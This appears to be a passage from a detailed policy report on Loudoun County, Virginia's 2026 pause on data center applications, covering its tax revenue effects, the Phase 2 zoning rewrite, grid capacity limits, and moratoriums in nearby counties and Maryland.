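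Dividing $130 million by $19.4 million gives 6.7 cents, so the rate would have to rise from 80.5 cents to about 87.2 cents per $100, or slightly more than 8 percent. Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025) reported that the average homeowner's bill was $6,280 in 2025. The bill should be about $6,420 in 2026, and the higher rate would add around $530.

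This assumes the whole shortfall is in the equipment tax. If data center buildings also lost value, each cent on the real estate tax rate would raise less, so the rate would have to rise further. Data center owners would pay at least a quarter of any increase, since they own at least that share of the taxable real estate.

By the same arithmetic, replacing all $1.3 billion would add about 67 cents to the rate, bringing it to nearly $1.50. The county therefore probably assumed that it would also have spent less when it estimated a rate of "more than $1" without data centers.

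The pause alone is unlikely to cause a 10 percent fall, because it slows growth without closing any existing data center. A drop in equipment purchases could cause one. If the county's servers were spread evenly across the first five years of the tax schedule, the county would tax an average of 32 percent of their original cost. If companies then bought nothing for a year, the average would fall to 21 percent and equipment tax would drop by about a third. Equipment provides about two thirds of the county's data center revenue, so companies would have to cut their purchases by a little less than half for one year to produce the 10 percent fall.

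The county would not have to raise the whole amount from homeowners at once, because in 2023 the board created a Revenue Stabilization Fund to protect the budget against swings in data center revenue. Hemstreet's fiscal 2026 proposal added $47.7 million to it. The original plan was to set aside more than $70 million. A fund of about that size would cover just over half of the shortfall for one year.

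### Investment and dependence

The Data Center Coalition based its November warning on the argument that companies avoid places where the rules might change. Earlier in 2026 the Loudoun Chamber, the local business association, made a similar argument against changes to state tax, saying that when Virginia changes the rules for one industry, other employers conclude that their investments may be vulnerable too. The Royal Examiner reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, advises localities to judge each data center separately instead of adopting a moratorium.

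The evidence for this warning is mixed. New applications stopped in Stafford County after it tightened its standards, but Amazon still bought land in Loudoun after by-right development ended. The warning is more convincing for new projects than for existing ones. Companies that already own buildings, fiber and power connections in the county have a strong reason to keep buying equipment for them, and a pause on applications doesn't prevent those purchases.

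Juli Briskman, who called the county "fiscally over reliant" on the industry, also said it was time to diversify the economy, News From The States reports. The budget figures support her concern, since data centers account for 69 percent of the new tax revenue in fiscal 2027 by the Loudoun Coalition's calculation. Whether the county can afford new teachers or another tax cut can therefore depend on when data center companies replace their servers.

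But the pause does not create another source of revenue, and finding one will be difficult. To collect $130 million from real estate tax alone, the county would need another $16 billion of property. At the average office value of $182 per square foot in Rizer's presentation, that is about 89 million square feet of offices, far more than all the existing data center space. Offices also bring in other taxes, so this estimate is somewhat too high, but it shows why the county has not replaced the industry.

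The county had begun to address its dependence on data center taxes before the pause. According to the Loudoun Coalition, the fiscal 2027 budget is part of a strategy to stop that dependence from rising, slow spending growth and return to revenue growth led by homeowners. The county is putting "excess" data center revenue into construction projects that it would otherwise borrow for. Local taxes now fund $1.25 billion of its six-year construction plan, up from $903 million in the plan adopted two years earlier. If revenue falls, the county can postpone a road or borrow to build it, which is easier than cutting school budgets.

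The coalition says the supervisors supported the budget unanimously and recognized that the data center buildout would end. Rizer similarly said in May that "we're about done" because the county was running out of suitable land. If they are right, growth in data center revenue would slow with or without a pause. That would make the industry's warning less alarming, but the county would still have to carry out its strategy even if it lifted the pause early.

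### The state's sales tax exemption

State decisions could affect Loudoun's current revenue more than the pause. Existing data centers benefit from Virginia's sales tax exemption every time they replace their servers. In 2026 the state Senate voted to end the exemption, which would have made companies pay at least 5.3 percent in sales tax (Fortune, 2026). On the $400 million of equipment in the earlier example, that is at least $21.2 million, compared with $26.56 million in county equipment tax over five years.

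The exemption costs $1.9 billion statewide, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*, though Fortune reports a projection of $1.6 billion a year. The state gives up most of this money, while Loudoun collects property tax on the same equipment. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports critics' claim that the exemption costs much more than data centers pay in property taxes. That is true if they compare the statewide cost with Loudoun's $1.3 billion alone. Across Virginia, The Daily Signal reports an estimate of $3.6 billion in local tax revenue from the industry and $1.7 billion in state revenue.

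Repeal would also benefit the county slightly. Loudoun includes sales tax in the original cost of equipment, so a 5.3 percent sales tax would raise its equipment tax by the same percentage. If purchases fell by slightly more than 5 percent, that gain would disappear, not counting the local share of the sales tax.

Rizer opposed repealing the exemption, saying that Virginia had promised it through 2035 and that companies were rethinking their investments while the legislature argued. Governor Abigail Spanberger and the House of Delegates also resisted the Senate's plan. Supervisor Laura TeKrony wanted the state to phase the exemption out.

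The dispute ended around June 30 with a compromise that kept the exemption and created a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, Potomac Local News reports. The state expects about $1.2 billion from the tax over two years. Companies that generate their own power must also pay it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A data center that draws a steady 15 megawatts would owe about $1.4 million a year at the full rate. The tax raises operating costs in Loudoun, but by much less than the sales tax would have in a year when a company replaced its equipment.

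A legislative subcommittee is studying the exemption and is due to make recommendations before the 2027 session. If the legislature then ends the exemption, companies could have a reason to buy less equipment for their Loudoun buildings while the county is still refusing to consider new ones.

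## What rules is the county writing during the pause?

The board adopted the pause to give county staff time to finish Phase 2 of the rewrite, which will set the standards a new data center must meet and identify the issues supervisors should weigh before voting on one.

County staff were still drafting the new rules in the fall of 2026. According to All Virginia News, the framework the county presented in early November lists the subjects staff intend to change. The county does not appear to have published any new distances or decibel limits, so the only firm numbers are in the existing ordinance.

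### A schedule that slipped

When the board approved the Phase 2 project plan in September 2025, staff hoped for a final vote in December 2026. Staff were still writing the language when the county held open houses on September 28 and 30, 2026, to get public comments on it. The Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy expects the draft to reach the Planning Commission in February 2027, and the county has been aiming for a final vote that spring. The disputes over Amazon's campus, grandfathering and the pause itself may have taken up staff time.

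If the board votes in the spring, the pause will outlast the rewrite by several months. But Phase 1 suggests the county could need the extra time. The board adopted Phase 1 six months after the Planning Commission was scheduled to review it. The commission considered that proposal at length, then recommended that the board reject it, according to the conservancy. If Phase 2 also takes six months from February, the board will vote in August 2027, about a month before the pause ends.

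If there is another long delay in writing the rules, the board would have to either extend the pause on weaker legal ground or go back to judging applications under the old standards. The Piedmont Environmental Council has urged the county to stay on schedule.

### Guidance for the board's votes

Clifton reports that staff planned to consider whether policy, zoning regulations or case-by-case conditions would best manage each problem. To limit noise, for example, the county could write in its comprehensive plan that a data center should not produce a hum audible in nearby homes, which would guide the supervisors without binding them. It could set a decibel limit for every new data center in the zoning ordinance. Or the board could attach a limit to one project when it approves a special exception.

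Almost every new data center now needs a special exception, so the guidance for voting on those exceptions may matter more than any single numeric standard. Staff want the comprehensive plan to explain how to judge a proposal's noise, light, energy and water use, effect on air quality, and fit with the area. The November framework would also change what an applicant must submit.

According to the Piedmont Environmental Council, data centers' use of drinking water in Loudoun tripled in four years to nearly 952 million gallons in 2025. If applicants had to submit forecasts of their water use on the hottest days, supervisors could compare cooling systems before voting.

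Vice Chair Michael Turner wants the county to recognize the Green Building Initiative's rating system, which he called a much more extensive environmental analysis than the LEED certification the county now discusses.

Written criteria could also help companies. Supervisor Caleb Kershner complained in 2025 that case-by-case approval had made zoning a gamble, and clearer guidance would make the board's votes easier to predict. It would also make refusals easier to defend. When the supervisors asked for a policy to keep data centers out of most of the Transition Policy Area, County Attorney Leo Rogers told them their motion alone would give them "a justifiable basis" for denying an application there, even before Phase 2 was finished.

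### Distance, height and screening

According to Murph, the board adopted design standards for data centers in 2014 but left out the large setbacks and significant noise testing that residents had asked for. The county later added a minimum distance, and the 2024 text of its ordinance requires data center structures to be at least 200 feet from a property line shared with residential land.

The Piedmont Environmental Council wants larger setbacks and more screening. The county has said it will review site layout and buffering, but has not said whether the 200-foot setback will change.

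A larger setback can rule out building on much of a site. Take a square 20-acre site, about 933 feet on each side, with homes along one edge. A 200-foot setback keeps structures off 4.3 acres. If the county chose 500 feet, the distance it used for grandfathering, that area would grow to 10.7 acres. At the roughly $3.8 million an acre that Amazon paid in Ashburn, the additional 6.4 acres would be worth about $24 million, although the owner could still use the land for trees and some parking.

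With homes along two adjoining edges, a 500-foot setback would leave 4.3 acres for structures. A two-story, 250,000-square-foot data center would cover nearly 3 of those acres, leaving little room for generators, cooling equipment or a substation. The setback could therefore come close to banning data centers on small sites, while only inconveniencing developers of large campuses.

Companies with less ground to build on will want taller buildings. Josh Levi of the Data Center Coalition made a related point in 2022, telling the board that owners of older data centers might want to add stories and make the buildings look more like offices (GlobeSt, 2022). Phase 2 also covers building heights, and it would make sense for the county to set heights and distances together.

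The present height limit depends on the zoning district. Within 400 feet of residential land, a data center's upper floors must also sit at least 15 feet behind the wall below, starting at the top of the second story or at 40 feet, whichever is lower. This step-back makes a wall look less massive but does little to hide the building. If a 100-foot data center stood 200 feet from the property line, its upper floors would be 215 feet away.

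The required planting takes time to screen a building. The ordinance calls for a planted buffer on an earth bank at least 6 feet high. At least 40 percent of the plants must be evergreen trees that are at least 8 feet tall when planted, so the screen could start at about 14 feet, far below the roof of a multistory data center. The county accepts existing woods or hills in place of the buffer if they hide the building equally well.

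Parking must be at least 50 feet from the shared property line. If no trees or other natural screening exist there, the owner must build a 10-foot bank with plants and a 10-foot fence on top. The county is reviewing its parking rules but has not published a proposed change. Parking seems to have drawn little argument, probably because data centers employ few people for their size.

### Noise limits

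Distance alone would not have solved the noise problem at the Vantage campus in Sterling. Development Docket (2026), a digest of local reporting, reports that one resident can hear the turbines inside her townhouse about half a mile away. That is 13 times the current setback.

The ordinance already subjects data centers to the county's noise study standards. Near homes, the owner must also put soundproof walls around outdoor mechanical equipment, including rooftop equipment. But the Vantage dispute shows that noise within the county's decibel limit can still disturb neighbors.

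The board's Transportation and Land Use Committee recommended stricter noise standards specifically for data centers. Supervisor Laura TeKrony also wanted the noise analysis to cover only data centers instead of the whole county. A rule only for data centers would avoid new limits on other businesses, but inspectors would have to separate a data center's sound from traffic, which has been difficult in Prince William County.

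The county also has to choose how to measure noise. On the usual A-weighted scale, a 70-decibel hum at 100 hertz counts as about 51 decibels and passes a 55-decibel limit. The C-weighted scale, which discounts low-frequency sounds much less, would count the same hum as almost 70. The county could add a separate C-weighted limit or set a limit for each frequency range. It is unclear which option staff prefer.

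The industry's public warnings in 2026 were mostly about the pause and grandfathering, so its position on a low-frequency limit is also unclear. Companies could reasonably object to the cost if the county expected them to rebuild existing cooling systems. Loudoun County's *Phase 1* web page, which also covers the second phase, says the county wants to reduce harms without "unduly burdening existing data centers". New buildings are therefore more likely to face the strictest limits, because their owners can choose quieter equipment from the start.

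### Diesel generators

The county already limits when companies can test generators next to residential land. From October through April, they can test only between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. From May through September, they can test only between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m., when many neighbors are at home or asleep. The county probably chose the summer hours to limit smog, which forms when sunlight acts on exhaust. Moving the summer tests to midday would make the nights quieter but could make the air worse.

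Data center companies near homes can run generators only for testing, commissioning, backup or emergencies. The Transportation and Land Use Committee wants Phase 2 to regulate emissions as well. Companies have permits for more than 4,000 diesel generators in Loudoun, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Additional Information* on a rezoning. The council argues that each new approval adds to the threat to local air quality. The industry's best reply is the state audit commission's finding that generators contribute only a small part of regional pollution.

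Because the state sets the emission limits, the county would probably have to regulate the generators' location and testing hours, or set conditions on individual projects. For example, a condition could require a company to install cleaner engines than the state requires.

### Gas turbines and batteries

When the board approved Vantage's project in 2023, the county's zoning rules counted "associated utility infrastructure" as part of a data center. Development Docket reports that this let Vantage put eight gas turbines in one of its three approved buildings without further review. If the county defined a power plant as a separate use, a company would need specific permission to install turbines, and neighbors would get a hearing.

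Residents and conservation groups may not get the restrictions they want on power generation at data centers. The Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy says county staff are considering "enablement of onsite power generation", which the Piedmont Environmental Council wants to limit. Companies need other sources of power because a grid connection can take many years. The county could try to satisfy both sides by allowing turbines, under strict noise limits, only until the utility connects the site, but it has not announced such a rule.

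Staff are also considering whether to regulate battery storage, which the data center standards do not mention. Batteries produce no exhaust and could partly replace diesel generators, although large installations raise concerns about fire.

The Piedmont Environmental Council objects to at least one battery project but not to the technology. In its *Loudoun Updates* (2025), the council criticized Cochran Tech Park, a proposal to put data centers and a large battery facility on what it called an environmentally sensitive site near Leesburg. But it has asked the county to promote battery and solar programs to offset some power demand.

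### Substations and the Fairfax example

Phase 2 would define electrical substations more clearly and add policies on where they should go and how companies should screen them. Residents have complained about how substations look, and the board has refused some because of the extra load they would bring. Better screening would help only with appearance, but a clearer definition could affect both issues, particularly if it distinguishes substations that serve one campus from those the wider grid needs.

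Fairfax County has already rewritten its rules for data centers and substations. Before 2024, it required a 50-foot planted strip between industrial and residential uses, according to Fairfax County. Its September 2024 amendment requires data centers to be at least 200 feet from an adjacent residential lot, the Gazette Leader reports. The county set a shorter distance for substations in December 2025. Save Pleasant Valley, a residents' campaign, says it is 100 feet, compared with 300 feet for data center equipment.

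| Rule near homes | Loudoun's 2024 text | Fairfax |
|---|---|---|
| Distance for data center buildings | 200 feet | 200 feet |
| Data center equipment on the ground | Must be behind a main building | 300 feet, according to Save Pleasant Valley |
| Distance for substations | No figure in the data center standards | 100 feet |

The Gazette Leader reports that the 200-foot rule applies to equipment as well as buildings. The 300-foot rule may cover only certain equipment, such as machinery with no building between it and the homes.

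Loudoun therefore already requires the same distance for data center buildings as Fairfax. If Loudoun copied Fairfax's substation rule, a substation could stand half as far from a house as the data center it served. Save Pleasant Valley calls the Fairfax distances inconsistent and says the supervisors ignored their Planning Commission's advice to keep substations farther away. A utility could answer that substations have to fit between existing power lines and customers, which limits where they can go.

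Fairfax still allows data centers by right in some districts if they meet every standard. A company that cannot meet the new standards needs a special exception (Schneider and DeLorenzo, 2024), and McGuireWoods' *Fairfax County Board Adopts Data Center Zoning Changes* says that almost all data centers will need one in practice. Fairfax's standards therefore send most companies to a board vote. Loudoun already requires that vote, so it needs guidance on which projects to approve more than it needs standards that keep bad projects from automatic approval.

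### What Phase 2 will leave alone

The county does not expect to redraw its zoning or comprehensive plan maps. A parcel where the ordinance allows data centers by special exception will stay eligible, even if people now think it is too close to homes. The new policy for the Transition Policy Area can still discourage data centers across a large area because it applies to place types the county has already mapped. TeKrony told developers there would be "no exceptions at all", but the plan is not binding and a future board could approve a rezoning.

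Phase 2 may not apply to the 23 unbuilt grandfathered projects. The 2025 resolution lets them proceed without a special exception, but it may not exempt them from every future design standard. The board could apply some of the new standards to them or write another exemption. Fairfax kept pending applications under its old rules in 2024. The Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy opposed the 2025 exemption because it thought state law on vested rights already gave owners enough protection.

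Land under older zoning ordinances, including the Ashburn campus that Amazon bought, could also be exempt from the new standards if Phase 2 amends only the current ordinance.

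## How much construction will the pause stop, and where could it go instead?

The pause will probably stop almost no construction before it ends in September 2027, because companies can keep building what the county has already approved. It will delay later projects that make up perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the data center space planned in Loudoun. Many of those projects would have had to wait for electricity anyway.

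### How much the county has frozen

The county does not appear to have published the floor area or power demand of the 33 suspended applications, so their size has to be estimated from other figures.

In April 2026 slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Rural Community Action Assembly*, Vice Chair Michael Turner counted 53 million square feet of data centers built in the county and 60 million in the pipeline. A month later Buddy Rizer, the economic development director, gave the same figure for built space but 44 million for space under development. Turner may have included proposals that still needed a board vote. If that explains the whole difference, the frozen applications cover about 16 million square feet.

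That is a high estimate. A low one is 5 million square feet, which assumes that each of the 20 applications that include a data center is for a single building of 250,000 square feet. The true figure is probably higher than that, because some proposals are for whole campuses. Spring Valley alone would have up to 3.25 million square feet.

Converting floor area to megawatts adds more uncertainty. Loudoun used 5,330 megawatts in 2025, or about 100 for every million square feet of data centers. New buildings are designed for much more power per square foot. According to Virginia Business, the developer EdgeCore has 1,800 megawatts built or under development across about 7 million square feet, or about 257 megawatts per million. Turner expects AI to raise the power used by a rack, a cabinet of servers, from between 10 and 14 kilowatts to more than 100.

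| Data centers in Loudoun | Floor area (million sq ft) | Power at the county's 2025 average | Power at EdgeCore's density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 53 | 5,330 MW (actual use) | Not applicable |
| Pipeline, Rizer's figure | 44 | 4,400 MW | 11,300 MW |
| Pipeline, Turner's figure | 60 | 6,000 MW | 15,400 MW |
| Suspended, low estimate | 5 | 500 MW | 1,300 MW |
| Suspended, high estimate | 16 | 1,600 MW | 4,100 MW |

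The county average is too high for data centers alone because it includes homes and shops. But Turner also describes the 53 million square feet as permitted space, and any of it that had not opened by 2025 would make the average too low. *Introducing POWERLESS*, a UCLA undergraduate thesis, puts the pipeline at 7,000 megawatts in 117 data centers, some under construction and others only planned. That figure is between those in the two power columns.

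Permitted space grew by 11.8 million square feet in 2025, according to Turner's figures. The space in the frozen applications equals 5 to 16 months of growth at that pace.

The pause also does not limit how much electricity existing buildings use. A company that replaces its old racks with AI equipment needs a board vote only if it also needs something like a new substation. So Loudoun's power demand could keep rising quickly even if the board approved no new data centers for years.

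### Land and power already limited building

Developers were running out of usable sites well before November. In Janney's *Beyond Loudoun* (2026), Ben Mann of the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield says Loudoun still has plenty of undeveloped land but little where a data center would be legal. Ross Litkenhous, whose company Oasis Digital Properties builds outside Northern Virginia, says nobody can find 500 acres of developable land in the county. He has an interest in saying so, but Rizer has made a similar point. The county's zoning causes part of this shortage by limiting where data centers can be built.

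Electricity is the tighter limit. By Turner's count, existing transmission lines can bring about 9,300 megawatts into Loudoun, though not all of that power reaches the lines that serve Data Center Alley. Three new lines would raise the total to 15,600 megawatts in 2028 at the earliest. These totals overstate what the county could use, because grid operators keep spare capacity in case a line fails and some lines carry power through the county to other places.

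Turner projects that Loudoun will need 17,750 megawatts by 2030, more than even the expanded lines could carry. Demand would have to more than triple again, as it did between 2020 and 2025, although he calls the projection a linear continuation of past growth. If the county added the same 3,730 megawatts as in those five years, it would need about 9,100. At the faster pace of 2025 alone, it would need about 11,300. In theory, the expanded lines could carry either amount, so the county as a whole would run short only if demand grew much faster than it did in 2025.

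Power is tightest in Data Center Alley, where Turner expects the new lines to deliver another 3,600 megawatts. The 44 million square feet Rizer cites would need 4,400 megawatts even at the county's present power use per square foot. Some of that space is outside the Alley, and it will not all open at once, but projects that were ahead of the frozen ones could still use most of the new capacity.

Virginia law requires utilities to serve every customer, so Dominion Energy cannot turn data centers away. Turner says utilities "delay but don't deny" requests when they lack capacity. Since July 2024, Dominion has warned large customers to expect to wait an extra 12 to 36 months. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency found that the projects planned in Northern Virginia far exceed what the grid can now support and that companies will not build all of them, according to Asianet Newsable's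 *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

Suppose a company needs three years to get a grid connection and two and a half years to get zoning approval and finish construction. A ten-month pause extends zoning and construction to about three years and four months, so the building opens four months late. If the connection takes five years, the pause doesn't delay the opening. This assumes that Dominion keeps the company's place in the queue while the county holds its application.

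Substations are the main exception, because freezing them lengthens the wait for power. At the Vantage campus in Sterling, the agreement that came with the board's approval of the Golden substation cut the wait for grid power by more than a decade. If any of the 12 frozen mixed-purpose substations would do the same for an approved campus, the pause could delay more computing capacity at that campus than it does by freezing new buildings.

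### Which computing has to be near Ashburn

The data centers in Data Center Alley mainly run cloud services, which let companies such as banks, retailers and streaming services rent computing power and storage instead of owning servers. A growing share of the equipment runs AI models.

Some cloud work has to stay close to existing sites. For example, a bank may keep its accounts in two data centers so that it can continue if one fails, and treat a payment as complete only when both have recorded it. Light travels about 124 miles through fiber in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), so a message to a second site 40 miles away and back takes about 0.65 milliseconds, while one to a site 600 miles away and back takes almost 10. With the farther site, a transaction that needs ten such exchanges in a row would take a tenth of a second instead of less than a hundredth.

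Cloud companies therefore expand in groups of data centers within the same region. Stafford County, about 40 miles south of Ashburn, is close enough for much of this work, but Alabama is too far away. The internet exchanges that first drew companies to the region are even harder to move.

AI training is more flexible about location. The chips have to be close to each other because they constantly exchange data, but the campus can be almost anywhere with enough power. Answering users' questions is also fairly flexible about location, since a chatbot often takes seconds to write a reply and users wouldn't notice another 10 milliseconds. Companies may still want to run AI near the data it uses, and much of that data is already in Ashburn.

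Juan Arias of the real estate data company CoStar told Janney that developers used to cluster around Dulles Airport for its fiber and grid connections, but now look along Interstate 95 toward Richmond, and farther away, for power. In fall 2024, Microsoft owned 11 of the 12 data center sites operating or under construction in Mecklenburg County, on the North Carolina border. Mann says companies with many buildings in one area also want some elsewhere, in case a single event takes them all offline.

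It is unclear how many of the frozen applications are for data centers whose work has to be done in Loudoun. Applicants who need to be in the county will probably wait for the moratorium to end, because they have few alternative locations.

### Prince William County

Prince William County, directly south of Loudoun, would be the natural alternative, but building there has become harder. It is close enough to Ashburn for almost any kind of cloud work, and at the end of 2025 it had 44 data centers and another 15 under development. In 2026, however, it lost or rejected two of the largest data center proposals in the country and then tightened its rules.

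The first was the Digital Gateway, a plan for 37 buildings and 22 million square feet beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. The courts voided the county's 2023 rezoning of the land in the dispute over public notice, so the developers would have needed another rezoning to build data centers there. Compass Datacenters dropped its appeal in April, according to Focus on NoVA's *Data Centers in Northern Virginia*. The last developer, QTS, withdrew around the start of July, before the case reached the Supreme Court of Virginia, according to Wittenberg's *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia’s data center capital* (2026).

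About a week later, on July 7, the supervisors rejected the Dulles South Innovation Center, which would have replaced 1,940 acres of homes and small farms just north of the Gateway site. The developers wanted the county to amend its comprehensive plan, a step toward rezoning. WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. It came at the end of a five-hour meeting with more than 100 public comments from supporters and opponents.

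The Digital Gateway alone was larger than the high estimate for everything Loudoun has paused, so its collapse probably removed more planned space from Northern Virginia than the pause delays. However, a project that size would have taken many years to build and connect.

Prince William also changed its by-right rules. In 2016 the county created a Data Center Opportunity Zone, where companies could build without special permission. Prince William County (2026) began revising the zone with a June 9 resolution, and the supervisors voted unanimously for the changes on September 22. The changes shrink the zone, and a new data center outside it will generally need a special use permit, which is similar to Loudoun's special exception. Data centers already built, under construction or operating under an existing site plan are exempt.

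Lewis also writes in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals* that the vote ended by-right approval countywide. But in the same article, Lewis describes a permit requirement that applies outside the zone and does not shrink the areas where companies are actively building. By-right approval probably survives in those areas, so Prince William may now be easier to build in than Loudoun for a company that already controls land there.

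The same night, the supervisors unanimously rejected a Dominion substation along Vint Hill Road. Dominion said the region needed projects like it to keep power reliable for homes and hospitals as well as data centers. Both counties are blocking or delaying substations, so a company that moves from Loudoun to Prince William could face the same wait for electricity.

Developers still want to build in the county. In August, one revived a plan for up to five data centers at a former campground in Gainesville, according to Focus on NoVA.

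### Other Virginia localities and Maryland

At least three other places in Virginia have adopted pauses: Fluvanna County, near Charlottesville; the city of Chesapeake, in the southeast; and Front Royal, in Warren County west of Loudoun. Front Royal adopted its pause in June 2026, and Chesapeake combined its pause with changes to its comprehensive plan. Frederick County, in the northwest, instead chose to prepare an amendment ending by-right approval, according to Venable.

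These decisions make it only slightly harder for a company leaving Loudoun to build elsewhere, because none of the four places is among the counties where CoStar found the most proposed data centers. They are more useful to Loudoun as evidence that it is not the only place pausing data centers. But if a court rejected one county's pause, the others would have reason to worry about theirs.

Maryland begins just across the Potomac River from Loudoun, and its largest suburban counties have adopted longer pauses.

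| Maryland county | Start | Length | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince George's | September 2025 | About three and a half months | Executive order |
| Prince George's | July 2026 | Two years | Moratorium adopted after a task force's review |
| Montgomery | June 2026 | Six months | Executive order |
| Montgomery | Summer 2026 | 18 months | Council bill, replacing the order |

A Maryland county's two-year pause is the longest in the state, Azha reports in *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development* (2026). Frederick and Baltimore counties have also adopted pauses, according to Venable.

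Montgomery's council voted unanimously for the longer version, which The Banner says developers will probably find harder to challenge than the executive order. It applies to facilities that need at least 25 megawatts, according to S&P Global (2026), so smaller data centers could still go ahead. One project in doubt is a campus that Atmosphere Data Centers has discussed with county planners for the site of a former coal-fired power plant in Dickerson. WTOP News (2026) reports that council member Will Jawando said he believed the developers had good intentions but that these did not amount to assurances.

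Montgomery's pause should last until early 2028 and Prince George's until mid-2028. Both end after Loudoun's, so a company with a large project would not save time by moving it to either county.

The restrictions now reach beyond counties. New York issued the country's first statewide order on data centers, S&P Global reports.

### What Virginia's legislature could change

The Virginia legislature will consider several moratorium bills when it meets in January 2027. Russet Perry, who represents part of Loudoun, and Danica Roem of Prince William proposed Senate Bill 843. It would stop local governments, the Department of Environmental Quality and the State Corporation Commission from approving data center building permits anywhere in Virginia from July 2027 until July 2030, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). It would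 also delay distribution lines, on-site power plants and related projects that serve only data centers.

The bill would affect Loudoun far more than the county's pause does. It would begin about two months before the pause ends and last three years. Because it applies to building permits, it could also stop any approved project, or any of the 23 grandfathered ones, still without permits in July 2027. If the bill looked likely to pass, owners would have a strong reason to get permits before then, which could speed up construction in Loudoun for a few months. The county could still hold hearings on rezonings and special exceptions, but a company that won approval would have to wait until 2030 to build.

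Governor Abigail Spanberger has proposed new rules but not a moratorium. On September 18 she signed Executive Order 22 and announced a "Data Center Accountability Framework", which would tighten environmental regulation, make the industry bear more of its costs and ban nondisclosure agreements between developers and local governments. Several environmental groups had asked her to stop new development while the state worked out the details, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (2026).

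In late November, Spanberger and the leading Democrats in the legislature set an agenda for the session that would require local approval for any data center using more than 25 megawatts and strengthen oversight of cooling water, as Schmidt and Heckt report in *Spanberger, Va. Democrats pitch medical debt relief, data center limits for 2027* (2026). Because the governor and her party's leaders back a different plan, the three-year moratorium seems unlikely to pass.

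The 25-megawatt rule would cover most new data centers. A 250,000-square-foot building would reach the threshold at about Loudoun's 2025 average power density, and a building of less than 100,000 square feet would reach it at EdgeCore's. Loudoun already requires a board vote for most new projects, so the rule would have more effect in counties that still allow data centers by right. It could also require a vote on some of Loudoun's grandfathered projects, depending on what lawmakers mean by "local approval" and whether they exempt projects already under way.

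If every Virginia county had to vote on large data centers, developers would have less reason to leave Loudoun to avoid a public hearing. They could still leave to find power, land or a county board more likely to approve their projects.

### What happened after earlier limits

The pauses in Virginia and Maryland are too recent to show their effect on building. The best evidence, from older limits in Loudoun and Stafford, suggests that construction continues for years after a county or utility restricts new projects.

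By Turner's figures, permitted floor space in the county grew by only 1.7 million square feet in 2022, the year Dominion briefly stopped connecting data centers. That was the smallest increase since 2017. Companies did not abandon the county, and permitted space grew by 3.8 million square feet in 2023, 9.3 million in 2024 and 11.8 million in 2025. But Dominion didn't announce the shortage until the summer, so it can't explain the whole slow year, and the AI boom probably caused much of the later growth.

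The end of by-right development in March 2025 did not stop construction either. Permitted space grew more that year than in any other year in Turner's figures, which begin in 2016, because companies were still working through projects with older approvals. The 2026 pause is therefore unlikely to cause a sharp fall in construction before about 2030.

The first signs of a change appear in new proposals, long before construction falls. Janney reports CoStar's figures from early 2026, which cover mostly large data centers:

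| Stage | Loudoun's share of Virginia's data centers |
|---|---|
| Operating | 58% |
| Under construction | 51% |
| Proposed | 16% |

CoStar counted roughly 140 proposed sites in the state, so Loudoun had about 22 of them. Stafford had more, with 18 percent of the sites, while King George had 12 percent and Hanover 10 percent. All three counties are south of the established cluster, and developers can find large sites near high-voltage lines there. These figures predate the pause by at least nine months, so much of the industry's new investment was already going elsewhere.

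The figures do not show how much of the shift came from Loudoun's rules. Litkenhous blames both zoning and power, while Arias calls access to power the first concern. A county's share can also fall because other counties receive more proposals, even if its own number does not drop.

Stafford County, where new applications stopped after the county tightened its standards in 2025, is closer to a test of regulation. But Potomac Local's *Stafford County Processes 11 Data Center Applications* (2026) reports that the county still had 16 projects in its pipeline in June 2026, five of them approved. Virginia Business reports that three projects totaling more than 7 million square feet are under construction. One is a Vantage campus expected to generate about $116 million a year in property tax, compared with the $316 million the whole county collected in its last fiscal year. Developers may have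 rushed to apply before the new standards took effect, which would exaggerate the later drop in applications.

### Is Loudoun likely to lose investment?

The Data Center Coalition's warning about disrupted investment plans is more convincing for Loudoun than for Virginia as a whole, because developers already have large projects elsewhere in the state. EdgeCore is building a $17 billion campus in Louisa County and another in Culpeper. Amazon is spending roughly $11 billion on two campuses in Louisa, and CleanArc announced a $3 billion campus in Caroline County in November 2025. Arias estimates that Virginia had about 35 percent of the data center space under construction in the United States in early 2026, compared with about 20 percent each for Texas and Arizona.

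That investment still produces tax revenue, but for other counties. Oasis expects its 485-acre campus in King George to generate $100 million to $120 million a year once complete. If a similar project went there because of Loudoun's rules, Loudoun would permanently lose the tax revenue, though the state's economy would lose little.

Some investment is also leaving Virginia. Oasis has secured a 700-acre site in Alabama, and the Data Center Coalition says other states are trying to copy Virginia's success. Prince William and the Maryland suburbs have tightened their rules since CoStar collected its figures, and Amazon had already dropped a third Louisa campus after local opposition. The next projects to leave Loudoun may therefore have to go farther than earlier ones.

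But moving to another county takes longer than waiting out the ten-month pause. EdgeCore bought its Culpeper land in July 2024 and expected its first power there in early 2028, about three and a half years later. Oasis does not expect to start developing a campus in Greensville County, near the North Carolina border, until late 2029, even if the county approves it. A company that already owns suitable land in Loudoun would usually open a data center sooner by waiting until September 2027 than by starting again elsewhere. A company that has not yet bought land can choose another county much more easily.

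Both types of company also have to guess what rules they will face after the pause. Tracy Baynard of McGuireWoods Consulting, which advises data center developers, told Janney that companies prefer places where they know exactly what the local government wants, because they can build faster there. If the county adopts clear Phase 2 standards on time, it could therefore win back some of the projects that the pause discourages.

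Another delay would have the opposite effect, and the Maryland pauses suggest that one is possible. Prince George's County began with an order that lasted less than four months, according to The BayNet's *Prince George’s County Pauses Data Center Development Amid Growing Debate* (2025), and adopted a two-year moratorium the following July. Montgomery County tripled the length of its pause within about two months. Loudoun has less legal freedom to extend its pause, but a developer choosing between Ashburn and Caroline County in 2027 has to consider that it might try.
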